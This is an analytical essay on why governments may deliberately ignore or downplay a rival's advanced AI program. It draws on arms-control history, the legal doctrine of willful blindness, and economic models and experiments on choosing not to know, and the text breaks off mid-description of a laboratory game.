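# Willful Ignorance of a Rival's Dangerous AI Program: Incentives, Precedents and Evidence

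## What it means to ignore a rival's program on purpose

Governments that compete in arms have to estimate what their rivals are building, usually from partial evidence. Willful ignorance here means avoiding, discounting or choosing not to seek evidence of a rival's program because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps warned that "pretending that countries are not making rapid progress" in artificial intelligence (AI) carries its own dangers.

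In a typical case, an intelligence chief tells a head of government that a rival state may be running a large, secret AI project. Satellite pictures show a data center, records show chip purchases through front companies, and several well-known researchers have stopped publishing. An analyst reads the same evidence as preparation for a commercial cloud service. If the leader accepts the alarming reading, every response has a drawback. A crash program costs money, a public accusation may wreck a negotiation, and sabotage risks war. Accepting the reassuring reading requires no immediate action. That reading may also be correct, which makes these cases hard to judge from outside.

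### AGI, superintelligence and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Specialists do not agree on the definition of either term. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues let each contributor define AGI, and Karl Mueller's definition included a capacity for autonomous self-improvement that others left out. Miles Brundage preferred not to base his argument on either term. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* counts AI as superintelligent if it performs thousands of functions "as well as or in some cases dramatically better than humans". That is much less demanding than "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", the definition that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has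 an Observability Problem* (2025) takes from an earlier strategy paper.

General-purpose models now write software, solve advanced problems in mathematics and forecast world events about as accurately as experts. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, described roughly that range in February 2026. It is best taken as a minimum, because by August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting weekly updates to many of the most powerful models. The United States leads. US experts cited in the Inquirer article put China perhaps six months or less behind in advanced models, though probably years behind in making the chips that run them. At an event recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from a US AI company put the lead at six to nine months and thought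 it would be closer to 18 without distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. US companies want their government to act against distillation, so the speaker has an interest in that estimate. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

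### Four situations that look alike

A government may lack information. The Washington Times (2025) described US policymakers as slowly acknowledging a "knowledge deficit" about what happens inside private AI labs. Officials who weigh the available evidence fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion have made an honest error, which is common in intelligence work.

Not looking is different because somebody has chosen it. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001), a sociological study of how people and governments keep atrocities out of mind, compares it to taking another route to avoid passing homeless beggars. One of the book's cases is the villagers around the Mauthausen concentration camp in Austria. Many told a historian forty years later that they had seen the smoke and heard rumors but had not asked many questions. A government can do the same by leaving a satellite pointed elsewhere, or by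 never asking for a follow-up to an analyst's worrying memo.

A leader may also know about a rival's program and say nothing in public. This strategic silence can have a respectable motive, such as protecting a source or keeping talks alive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some Chinese officials have talked privately about forms of arms control for AI. This is thin evidence, but it illustrates how what officials announce can differ from what they believe, which makes public speeches a poor guide to their private estimates.

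Other leaders know about the threat, and may even say so, but do not act. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, said that officials excuse their passivity partly by saying that AGI will change everything. They use the expectation of a larger event later as a reason to neglect the smaller one already under way. One security expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed attributed the problem to a "visceral belief gap" rather than missing information. Inaction can also be sound policy when every available response would do more harm than the threat.

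Leaders are willfully ignorant when they choose not to look for evidence of a rival's program or explain away evidence they already have. Staying silent or not acting does not count unless they have talked themselves out of a belief to feel comfortable with their silence or inaction.

### Denying that it exists, denying that it matters

Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. Literal denial is the claim that nothing happened. Interpretive denial accepts the fact but renames it, as when officials call torture "moderate physical pressure". Implicatory denial accepts both the fact and its name but rejects the consequences that would normally follow. For a rival's weapons or AI program, two categories are enough. Denial of existence is the claim that there is no program. Denial of importance is the claim that the program is real but does not matter, and it includes both renaming the program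 ("that is a cloud service") and dismissing its consequences ("they may well build it, and the balance of power will stay where it is").

Other countries can detect the shock waves and fallout from a nuclear test, and after one it is hard to keep disputing whether the program works. AI development has no equivalent event. Kreps points out that AI also lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Pruet and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries inside a data center that outsiders can barely observe.

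Secrecy of that sort could help someone deny that a covert project exists, but much of the AI race is conducted in the open. Companies on both sides release and advertise models, and Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that Washington and Beijing have both made global AI leadership a strategic imperative. Claiming that the rival has no serious program would contradict this public evidence. Claiming that the program does not matter is easier to defend, because the speaker can call each new model impressive but still short of AGI, and without an agreed threshold nobody can show at the time that the speaker is wrong.

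Experts also disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Within the one volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumed a window of 15 to 30 years. Such disagreement leaves room for motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Ziva Kunda's review of the research, *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), concluded that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications. A leader who prefers a later date for AI can find such justifications in existing forecasts, some of them by distinguished experts.

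Some of these arguments are good. James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. Submarines and mobile launchers would remain very hard to find all at once, no government could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and a country facing a near-perfect missile defense could deliver its weapons by other means. If he is right, a rival reaching AGI gives less reason for extreme measures than many people fear. An official who says "it does not matter much" may be in denial or may have read Fearon and found him convincing, and the statement alone does not show which.

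### A three-part test

Three questions help to tell willful ignorance from honest error:

1. Was credible evidence available to the person deciding?
2. Did that person stand to lose by its being true?
3. Did that person treat it more skeptically than equally good evidence for the welcome conclusion, or stop the inquiry?

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court considered a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, that had copied a French company's deep fryer. Pentalpha bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and he found no problem. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, said willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and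 to take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not. The court found a lower court's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, too loose, but still ruled against Pentalpha.

The three-part test gives the same answer. Pentalpha had the fryer, profited by selling a cheaper version, and withheld the one relevant fact from the person whose job was to check. The legal test, however, requires a finding about what the defendant believed. Leaders seldom leave a record of their beliefs, so the historical test relies on their stake instead, which budgets, elections and treaty texts can establish. This makes it easier to apply but weaker. Three affirmative answers create a strong presumption, but a new archival document could still overturn it.

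Unequal treatment is the hardest part to establish. People tend to demand stronger evidence for unwelcome claims than for welcome ones. Some psychologists object that this extra scrutiny is often good reasoning, because a report that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence deserves more doubt than one that fits it. A leader with ten years of files describing a rival as backward may reasonably hesitate over the first memo that describes it as advanced. A fair test therefore compares how the leader treated welcome and unwelcome evidence of similar quality, with some allowance for what the leader already had reason to think. Better signs of willful ignorance are raising the standard of proof each time the evidence meets it and ordering an end to intelligence collection.

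### What a leader stands to lose

The stake in the second question can take several forms, the plainest of which is spending. Mueller notes, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that most of the burden of protective measures comes up front, through direct spending, duplicated investments and slower research. A scheme that leaves some weak points open may provide very little protection, because an attacker will choose those. Escalation is a more serious concern. A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and Mueller warns that one between the United States and China could lead, directly or indirectly, to a major war. Even a threat limits the leader's later choices, since one way to make a threat believable is to make it politically damaging to abandon.

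Calling a rival's AI program dangerous also harms trade and diplomacy. A government that has done so can hardly keep selling the rival the chips the program runs on, so exporters lose a market. Signing a treaty with the rival or hosting its leader becomes awkward. The accusation could also end talks about AI itself, such as the dialogue Mueller recommends between Washington and Beijing on reducing AI risks.

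Blame for past policy falls on people more than on countries. If a program has been growing for five years, an official approved the exports or told the legislature there was nothing to worry about, and may still be in office. Cohen includes "It didn't happen on my watch" in his collection of everyday expressions of denial.

Limited time in office gives the same people an opposing incentive to wait. Chorev and Predd argue that decision-makers could be forced to deal with AI this decade, if not during the current presidential term. They also note that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst of what followed. Pruet and colleagues remark that much of the argument about when far more capable AI will arrive is now over whether it will take two years or ten, and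 that both are very short for institutions. The difference matters greatly to a president with three years left, because a problem that arrives in ten years will fall to a successor.

All of this is reason to expect that leaders will be tempted to ignore a rival's program, but the drawbacks of knowing about it are not evidence of how often they give in.

### Missing a real threat and seeing a false one

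A false negative means missing a real threat, and a false positive means seeing a threat that does not exist. Willful ignorance leads to false negatives, but many false negatives have innocent causes.

AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical AI example of each. In the false negative, US spy agencies fail to notice that Chinese developers are using a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first. Something similar but milder has already happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less money and infrastructure than comparable US models required, which it credited partly to better algorithms. Chips and data centers were therefore the wrong measures of Chinese progress. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, apparently because no proper warning had reached them. Under the three-part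 test, their ignorance was innocent, but that doesn't settle whether someone lower down had chosen not to look.

In the false-positive scenario, US analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China retaliates. The scenario deserves some concern because a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for stability than what the AI can do also applies here, so a state could attack over a capability that never existed.

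Which error is worse depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. If capabilities rise gently as resources grow, the country that is behind loses little by waiting and can make up a missed year. If capabilities jump, a small lead could become decisive, and the country that missed the signs may have no time to respond. Nobody knows which case holds, and that uncertainty encourages delay. The OpenAI paper warns that this uncertainty may already have produced "a period of false stability", in which costly preparations seem premature because experts have not agreed that they are needed.

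There are also pressures to exaggerate a rival's program. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) noted that fears of a rival's progress, especially in the nuclear competition, have at times proved overblown and expensive, and that cognitive and cultural biases lead people to see threats where there are none. Some people benefit from threat inflation, which is presenting a rival's program as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. Mueller observes that AI companies have strong incentives to talk up what AGI will do, because this attracts investment. In these cases, the three questions can be reversed to ask who gained if the threat was real and whether they held the reassuring evidence to a harsher standard.

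## Strategic arguments: why detecting a threat may bring no response

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that better intelligence about a rival's program would often help very little. Around 1960, Washington was considering a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate concerned how to catch a country that cheated. Iklé asked what governments would do once they had caught one, first in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in a Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection* (1961).

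### Detection deters only if a response follows

A government thinking of breaking an agreement weighs what it would gain against what it would suffer. Getting caught harms it only through what other countries then do, so it has reason to study its victim's politics as closely as the inspectors. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that a violator will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

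Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors catch 95 percent of violations but the injured country responds to only one in five of those they catch. A violator then faces a response 19 percent of the time. Perfect detection would raise that to 20 percent, whereas responding to half of the detected violations would raise it to 47.5 percent. Let p be the chance of detection, r the chance of a response after detection, G the violator's gain and C the loss that a response imposes on the violator. On average, the violator benefits from cheating whenever G is greater than p × r × C. Spending more on satellites raises p, which may already be high, but does not raise r.

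### Four possible consequences

Iklé examined four things that might make a violator hesitate. He put little faith in world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". He thought international organizations might help governments stay willing to punish violators, but he expected violators to exploit those organizations' weaknesses too.

The injured country could also react politically, for example with economic sanctions. According to Roberts, Iklé expected these to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, though the adventurous are presumably more likely to cheat. He also doubted that governments would keep sanctions going, because the injured country has other business with the violator and its leaders may prefer long-term policies that seem "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion".

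A military response might aim only to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side secretly tests weapons, the other resumes testing. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the terms above, a response that only cancels the gain makes C equal to G, so cheating yields an average of G × (1 − p × r). That is more than zero unless detection and response are both certain. With the invented numbers, the violator keeps its gain 81 percent of the time and otherwise breaks even.

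Only measures that go beyond restoration can leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. The injured country would treat the violation as evidence of hostile intent, give up negotiated restraint and build forces it would not otherwise have built. To deter a violation when a response is only 19 percent likely, that buildup would have to harm the violator by more than five times what it gained. The injured country would also bear what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", a heavier defense burden and the risk of a faster arms race, and he expected doves to resist because of the danger of nuclear war. A rival can work out in advance that the response most likely to deter it is also the one the injured government least wants to carry out.

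### Reasons to call the evidence inconclusive

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who sat on the intelligence committee, reworked the political part of Iklé's argument in a 1983 article. President Reagan's national security adviser sent the president the article that October, and a copy is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop wanted to discredit the arms control process of the time, so his version is hostile, but he explained the incentives more fully than Iklé did in his remark about long-term policies.

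Wallop argued that violators seldom confess, so politicians doubt that their evidence will convince the public. Those who staked their reputations on the agreement would also suffer if voters saw it as a failure. A leader who announces a violation must then propose a new policy, which will probably be more expensive and more frightening than the old one, and few will volunteer for that if they can dismiss the violation as "insignificant". Iklé's own example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from acknowledging German rearmament.

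While negotiations continue, a leader can always say that this is a bad time to accuse the other side. Wallop argued that the timing does not improve, because getting along with a rival becomes more valuable as its arsenal grows. If he is right, the temptation to ignore a threat increases with the threat. Allies add to this temptation, because each treats the others' hesitation as a reason to hesitate too.

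Worry about proof makes it tempting to deny that a threat exists, since the easiest course is to call the evidence inconclusive, while worry about cost makes it tempting to deny that the threat matters. Wallop gave an example of denying importance from 1980, when US intelligence saw Soviet crews practicing reloading their missile silos. By Wallop's account, a CIA official told senators not to worry about extra missiles because nobody could fire anything after a first nuclear exchange. Under questioning, the official conceded that neither he nor the agency had worked out what it would take to stop the reloading. If Wallop's account is fair, the official had presented a comforting assumption as a finding.

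Another of his examples is much weaker. Wallop complained that in 1977 some US geophysicists successfully lobbied for a more lenient way of estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests, because the existing method kept producing results that were awkward for arms control. If that was their reason, they treated the evidence unequally. But two geophysicists writing in Scientific American attributed the apparent breaches of the 150-kiloton limit to a miscalibrated curve, and Wallop himself saw little reason to prefer one method to the other. The change alone does not show whether the geophysicists were correcting a mistake or avoiding unwelcome results.

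### How the argument has held up

Opponents of arms control often cite the title of Iklé's "After Detection—What?" as though the answer were obviously "nothing". Roberts objected that Iklé meant it as a real question and had proposed a program of responses. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, from which Roberts inferred that cheating overall had not seemed bad enough to deter presidents or the Senate. The inference is reasonable, but governments that had persuaded themselves not to notice violations would also have signed new treaties.

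Treaties had also gained inspectors, review conferences and standing commissions for complaints. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the early 1990s. Still, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed since 1961, although the setting had changed fundamentally.

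Roberts raised a problem that Iklé had not foreseen, which is that allies may distrust the accuser's evidence. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many of its allies, who came to distrust US evidence in general. Roberts also suspected that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the accused. A poor record of accusations gives honest skeptics a reason to doubt the next one and gives other governments an excuse not to act on it.

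In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) ask the same twelve questions about four historical cases: Germany after the First World War, Iraq after 1991, North Korea, and a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar case comes closest to a direct test of Iklé's argument that even near-certain detection may fail to deter a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, 700 kilometers from the nearest border, apparently because it expected to be able to tolerate the American reaction.

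The outcome fits his pessimism less well. The United States found the radar in 1983 and refused every compromise until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989 to destroy it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the Soviet Union might have held out longer under another leader. They also note that US allies doubted the violation was serious but had no say, because the treaty had only two parties. So a democracy can detect a violation, say so and keep up the pressure for six years, at least when it doesn't need a coalition. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it.

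These cases cannot show how often governments look away, because the researchers picked only broken agreements. Broader claims have the same weakness. In the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), an admirer writes that the book shows American idealism about treaties going wrong repeatedly for a century, but the rate of failure cannot be calculated from a list of failures alone.

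Iraq shows the opposite danger, that governments willing to respond will act on a wrong estimate. Because Iraq would not account for its chemical and biological stocks, the US and British governments became more convinced that it still had large ones. After the 2003 invasion, they discovered that Iraq had destroyed almost all of them, most of them soon after the 1991 war. Iklé's readiness to go beyond restoration helps against real violators but makes a false positive far more harmful.

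### The slow Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the standard account of how intelligence can fail through honest error. Her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor concluded that US officials had the relevant signals in 1941 but lost them among "a plethora of irrelevant ones", and that the warnings became obvious only afterward. She later examined a different kind of failure in a 1979 essay, *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, and an unpublished manuscript. James Johnson and Robert Zarate quote from this later work in *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (Washington Examiner, 2005).

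In a slow Pearl Harbor, "the change at any given time seems innocent enough", but the changes add up to a disaster. Suppose a rival enlarges a forbidden force by 5 percent a month. After a year the force is 80 percent larger. A government that would treat a sudden 25 percent jump as a crisis never sees one, because each month it compares the force with its size the month before, which it has already decided to tolerate.

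Wohlstetter observed that "after each small change even hindsight is not very clear", and that people can argue endlessly even about the total change. This complicates the three-part test, because investigators who ask only whether the latest report was alarming enough to count as credible evidence may answer no every time. They have to ask what all the evidence collected by a given date showed, and whether anyone was assessing it as a whole.

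She found many reasons for choosing to overlook small violations. A reason common to many of her examples was "the desire to keep an existing agreement intact, or to keep relations calm", in order to negotiate another agreement. Britain's handling of Nazi rearmament was one of her cases. Johnson and Zarate added the case of North Korea, which signed a nuclear deal with the United States in 1994, accumulated enough plutonium for several weapons through a series of ambiguous violations, and left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 2003.

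A rival's AI program poses Wohlstetter's problem more than Iklé's, because it advances by frequent small releases and has no equivalent of a nuclear test. One of Wallop's motives is absent, since no politician has staked a reputation on a treaty that the program would break, but the wish to keep relations calm remains.

Wohlstetter recommended taking small changes seriously and responding with proportionate countermoves. But a harmless series of small changes looks the same in its early stages as a dangerous one. A government that responds to every step will respond to many harmless ones, and the rival may see those responses as a slowly growing threat.

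### When rivals keep each other's secrets

Iklé and Wohlstetter treat a missing response as a failure, but the political scientist Austin Carson doubts that the response is always missing. His book *Secret Wars* (2018) begins with a puzzle from the Korean War. US intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones, yet Washington helped keep it secret.

Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, explains why a government that detects a rival's covert intervention may say nothing. Two governments may want to fight over something without fighting a world war. The dangers are that angry publics and politicians will demand retaliation and that each side will misread how far the other means to go. Secrecy helps with both. A government that hides its intervention avoids an open provocation, and its rival reciprocates by saying nothing when it detects the intervention.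 Carson calls this collusion, though the two sides usually recognize a shared interest without arranging anything.

The idea depends on the difference between knowing something and acknowledging it. Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theater with a stage and a backstage. Rival governments can see each other backstage, where the public can't. A government that keeps strategic silence doesn't publicly acknowledge what it sees there, but it can still do a good deal about it. During the Spanish Civil War, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and adjusted its own, taking care not to strengthen the hawks in Britain and France.

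Carson's theory fits his own cases fairly well. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler reported that it got both the outcome and the process right in 12 of 16 interventions. Jessica Weeks objected that leaders who appear to do nothing risk looking weak at home, which matters most in democracies, and that the book contains few purely covert interventions by democracies. Carson accepted that looking weak is a real drawback, but suggested that leaders can ease it by briefing hawkish legislators behind closed doors.

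Schuessler's own objection matters more for AI. He thought the governments in Carson's cases could tolerate losing and so were willing to fight quietly, but he did not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. His argument suggests that leaders would be much less inclined to keep a rival's AI program secret if they believed it could decide the balance of power. If they stayed silent, it would more likely be because they believed the program was not decisive, whether or not they had reached that belief fairly.

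In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson extend the reasoning about covert intervention in wars to nuclear proliferation. They argue that publicizing violations can weaken the rules it is meant to defend. Governments that learn cheating is more common than they thought may stop expecting others to comply, and neighbors that feel more threatened by the violator may want weapons of their own. Enforcers who understand this expose some violations and keep quiet about others.

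Another, simpler reason for silence is that disclosing evidence can expose the sources and methods that produced it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments often withhold evidence of violations to protect them. International organizations that can keep a secret let governments share the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

Iklé wanted the public to see authoritative evidence because voters would have to support the response. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can do damage when no remedy follows. Together, their arguments make exposure without punishment look like the worst choice, because the violator learns that it can withstand the reaction and everyone else learns that cheating is common.

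### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Confidential records should show whether a silent government has talked itself out of a threat or is quietly dealing with it.

| Where to look | Willful ignorance | Strategic silence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimates | Officials demand more proof each time the evidence improves | Officials describe the rival's program plainly |
| Intelligence collection after the first report | It shrinks, or nobody orders a follow-up | It continues or grows |
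| Private action | None, or none that rests on the alarming estimate | Spending, deployments or private warnings change |
| Reaction when an outsider publishes the evidence | Officials doubt it in private as well as in public | Officials may deny it in public but accept it in private |

The table omits motive because motive separates the two less well than it seems to. A leader who knows the facts can decide that an arms treaty is worth more than one violation of it, or can keep quiet for a shabby reason. Baldwin, on Wallop's telling, kept quiet for a shabby reason, since he could hardly have hidden German rearmament from voters for electoral reasons without believing it was happening. That makes his a case of silence, even if a discreditable one. Iklé's complaint therefore covers more than willful ignorance, and historians who count every case of inaction as denial will greatly overcount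 it.

The size of the private response also helps show whether a government is quietly managing a threat. Dan Reiter pointed out in Goddard's roundtable that the more troops a government sends, the harder its involvement is to hide. The same limit applies to answering a rival's weapons program. A government can warn the other side privately or shift some intelligence spending without telling the public, but it can't conduct a large rearmament in secret for long. If, by its own estimates, it needs a large response but makes only one that fits in a classified budget, it is not managing the threat, even though it may still believe those estimates.

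A lack of archival evidence proves little either way. Reiter noted that governments that wanted secrecy at the time often conceal or destroy the records later, and that evidence tends to be thinnest for authoritarian governments and for recent or small operations. Outsiders now supply some of the missing evidence. Winter-Levy describes how commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators expose covert activity that only governments could once detect. Once such evidence is public, officials can no longer claim they had none, and what they then ask their analysts to do reveals more about their beliefs than their earlier silence did.

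## Models and experiments on choosing not to know

In the textbook theory of rational choice, nobody turns down free information, because a person can always learn something and then ignore it. Economists have since built models in which a sensible person turns it down, often because ignoring it after learning it would have bad consequences. Experimenters have also measured how often people turn down information by paying thousands of them to make small decisions.

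### A leader who gains by not looking

This illustration uses invented numbers. A rival's program is a real threat with probability 0.3. If it is real and nobody responds, the state loses 100, and the leader personally bears 10 of that. Responding averts the harm, but the leader loses 20 and, for simplicity, the state also loses 20. If others learn that the leader confirmed a threat and then ignored it, the leader loses a further 25. An intelligence chief offers to find out for certain whether the threat is real, free of charge.

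| Leader's choice | Leader's cost if the threat is real | Leader's expected cost | State's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, and respond to a real threat | 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Look, and do nothing | 10 + 25 = 35 | 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Do not look | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

A leader who looks and finds a real threat will respond, since 20 is less than 35. But declining the offer leaves the leader 3 better off and the state 24 worse off.

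The leader refuses the report because of the penalty for known inaction. Without it, the leader would have no reason to avoid the report and no reason to act on it either, because they would lose 10 by doing nothing and 20 by responding. Even a token penalty would give the leader a reason to avoid the report. If it were 1 instead of 25, a leader who looked would still do nothing, and would expect to lose 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, compared with 3 by not looking.

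Suppose the public also punishes a leader who did not look, whenever the threat turns out to be real. If that penalty is N, not looking costs 0.3 × (10 + N), which is more than 6 once N is above 10, so the leader looks and responds. The original penalty has to stay, or the leader would look and do nothing. A court that treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge, as the US Supreme Court did with the fryer maker Pentalpha, in effect applies the same 25 whether someone knew or chose not to know.

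The probability of the threat doesn't change the leader's choice. At 0.9, the leader expects to lose 18 by looking and 9 by not looking, so the leader still refuses, and the state's loss from the refusal grows from 24 to 72. (This assumes that nobody would blame the leader for not looking, which is hard to believe when the threat is so likely.) The choice depends heavily on the leader's share of the harm. At the original probability, a leader who bore 25 of the 100 would expect to lose 7.5 by not looking and 6 by looking, and would ask for the report.

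### Ignorance as self-control

Unlike the leader in the illustration, who fears other people's judgment, the person modeled in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) fears only their own future weakness. This person consumes something that may harm them later and can learn how harmful it is through free sampling. Their preferences are inconsistent over time, so later harm matters less to them once temptation arrives than it did beforehand, and they cannot commit to any future decision.

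Carrillo and Mariotti showed that such a person may stop sampling before reaching the answer. In equilibrium, none of the person's successive selves would want to behave differently given what the others do. Whenever the person stops early in equilibrium, every self is better off than it would be with complete learning.

An invented example shows how this could work. Smoking a cigarette tomorrow will give a person a pleasure of 10 and cause a later harm of either 15 or 35, with equal chances. Today the person weighs pleasure and harm equally, and so would rather not smoke in either case. Tomorrow the person will give the later harm only half weight, and will smoke if half the expected harm is less than 10. Without knowing the harm, the person expects 25, half of which is 12.5, and abstains. If the person learns that the harm is 15, half of it is 7.5, and the person smokes.

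In this case, ignorance protects the person from news that is too reassuring. Defense planners who stay prepared because they fear the worst would have a similar reason not to ask for a better estimate of the rival if they expected a moderate one to tempt a later government into cuts they would regret. Self-discipline of this kind therefore explains lasting exaggeration of a rival more easily than it explains denial.

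People also avoid information so that they can indulge themselves. In the experiment reported in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 percent of subjects offered restaurant-style meals chose to ignore free calorie information, and this led at-risk subjects to consume significantly more. A government that skips an assessment so that it can keep trading with a rival avoids information for a similar reason.

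### How denial spreads through a group

Leaders decide in groups, and Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when one member's denial makes another's more likely. In his model, the members of a group share a project or policy and see the same good or bad news about it. Each then decides whether to continue. A member's payoff depends on their own choice with weight α and on the average choice of the others with weight 1 − α. Continuing is worth θH after good news and θL after bad news, and q is the chance of good news. While they wait for the outcome, members enjoy expecting a good one and dread a bad one. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop, or explain it away, which is comforting for a time but means continuing with a failing policy.

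If θL is positive, the others' refusal to stop still does a member some good. Their optimism makes the bad news less bad and therefore easier to face. If θL is negative, their refusal to stop makes the member's true situation worse, and the member has more reason to look away. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". He proves that the same group can settle into either general realism or general denial when

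(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and members give moderate weight to the pleasures of hope. The left side is the basic attraction of believing in the good state, with the other members' behavior held fixed. The right side is the harm that their denial does to a member, which that member can avoid recognizing for a while by joining in.

With invented values of q = 0.7, θH = 10 and θL = −10, the left side of the condition is 6. If only a fifth of each member's payoff depends on their own choice, the right side is 8, so denial can spread. If half the payoff depends on their own choice, the right side falls to 5 and the condition fails.

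With a small penalty of 0.5 for pressing on, and none for the mental effort of denial, a person whose payoff depends entirely on their own choice would begin to deny bad news only if the pleasure of hope counted for more than 1.05 times as much as the outcome itself. In the group where a member's own choice counts for a fifth of the payoff, everyone denies bad news once hope counts for more than 0.25 times as much as the outcome. Between about 0.21 and 0.25, the group could either deny the news or accept it. Members of such a group gain little by being right alone. If a cabinet will go on licensing chip exports to a rival whatever the finance minister thinks, believing the alarming estimate will worry the minister without giving them any influence.

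Bénabou also modeled people who would rather learn their fate later than sooner. They choose in advance not to find out, and this ignorance spreads when it adds to the risks that others bear. In a hierarchy, attitudes to bad news spread mostly from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistake can ruin subordinates, whose own mistakes barely affect the leader. Subordinates may therefore come to share a leader's disbelief without any instruction, so a historian who finds no order to suppress a report cannot rule out willful ignorance among leaders.

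His account of financial booms includes politicians and regulators, whose careers would suffer in a crash, so they should normally try to dampen the enthusiasm. But once the boom has gone so far that large losses are certain if the bad news is true, they have a reason to become believers too, and they fail to take steps that would have limited the damage. An official who has allowed a rival's program to grow for years is in much the same position. Worse news can shock a group out of its denial, but it can also drive a realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied.

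Bénabou gives everyone identical information to exclude herding, in which people follow others who may know more than they do. Real ministers have seen different files, so a cabinet that appears to be deluding itself may consist of people who each made an honest mistake by drawing a reasonable inference from their colleagues' calm. The condition also establishes only when denial can spread. Finding out how common it is requires observation, and in 2013 Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, only case studies and official inquiries.

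### Hidden payoffs in the laboratory

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. One participant, the decider, chooses between option A, which pays the decider $6, and option B, which pays the decider $5. In the open version, the decider knows that an anonymous partner gets $1 under A and $5 under B. In the hidden version, the partner's payments are equally likely to be the same as in the open version or swapped. If they are swapped, A is better for both people. The decider can click a button to find out for free which case applies.

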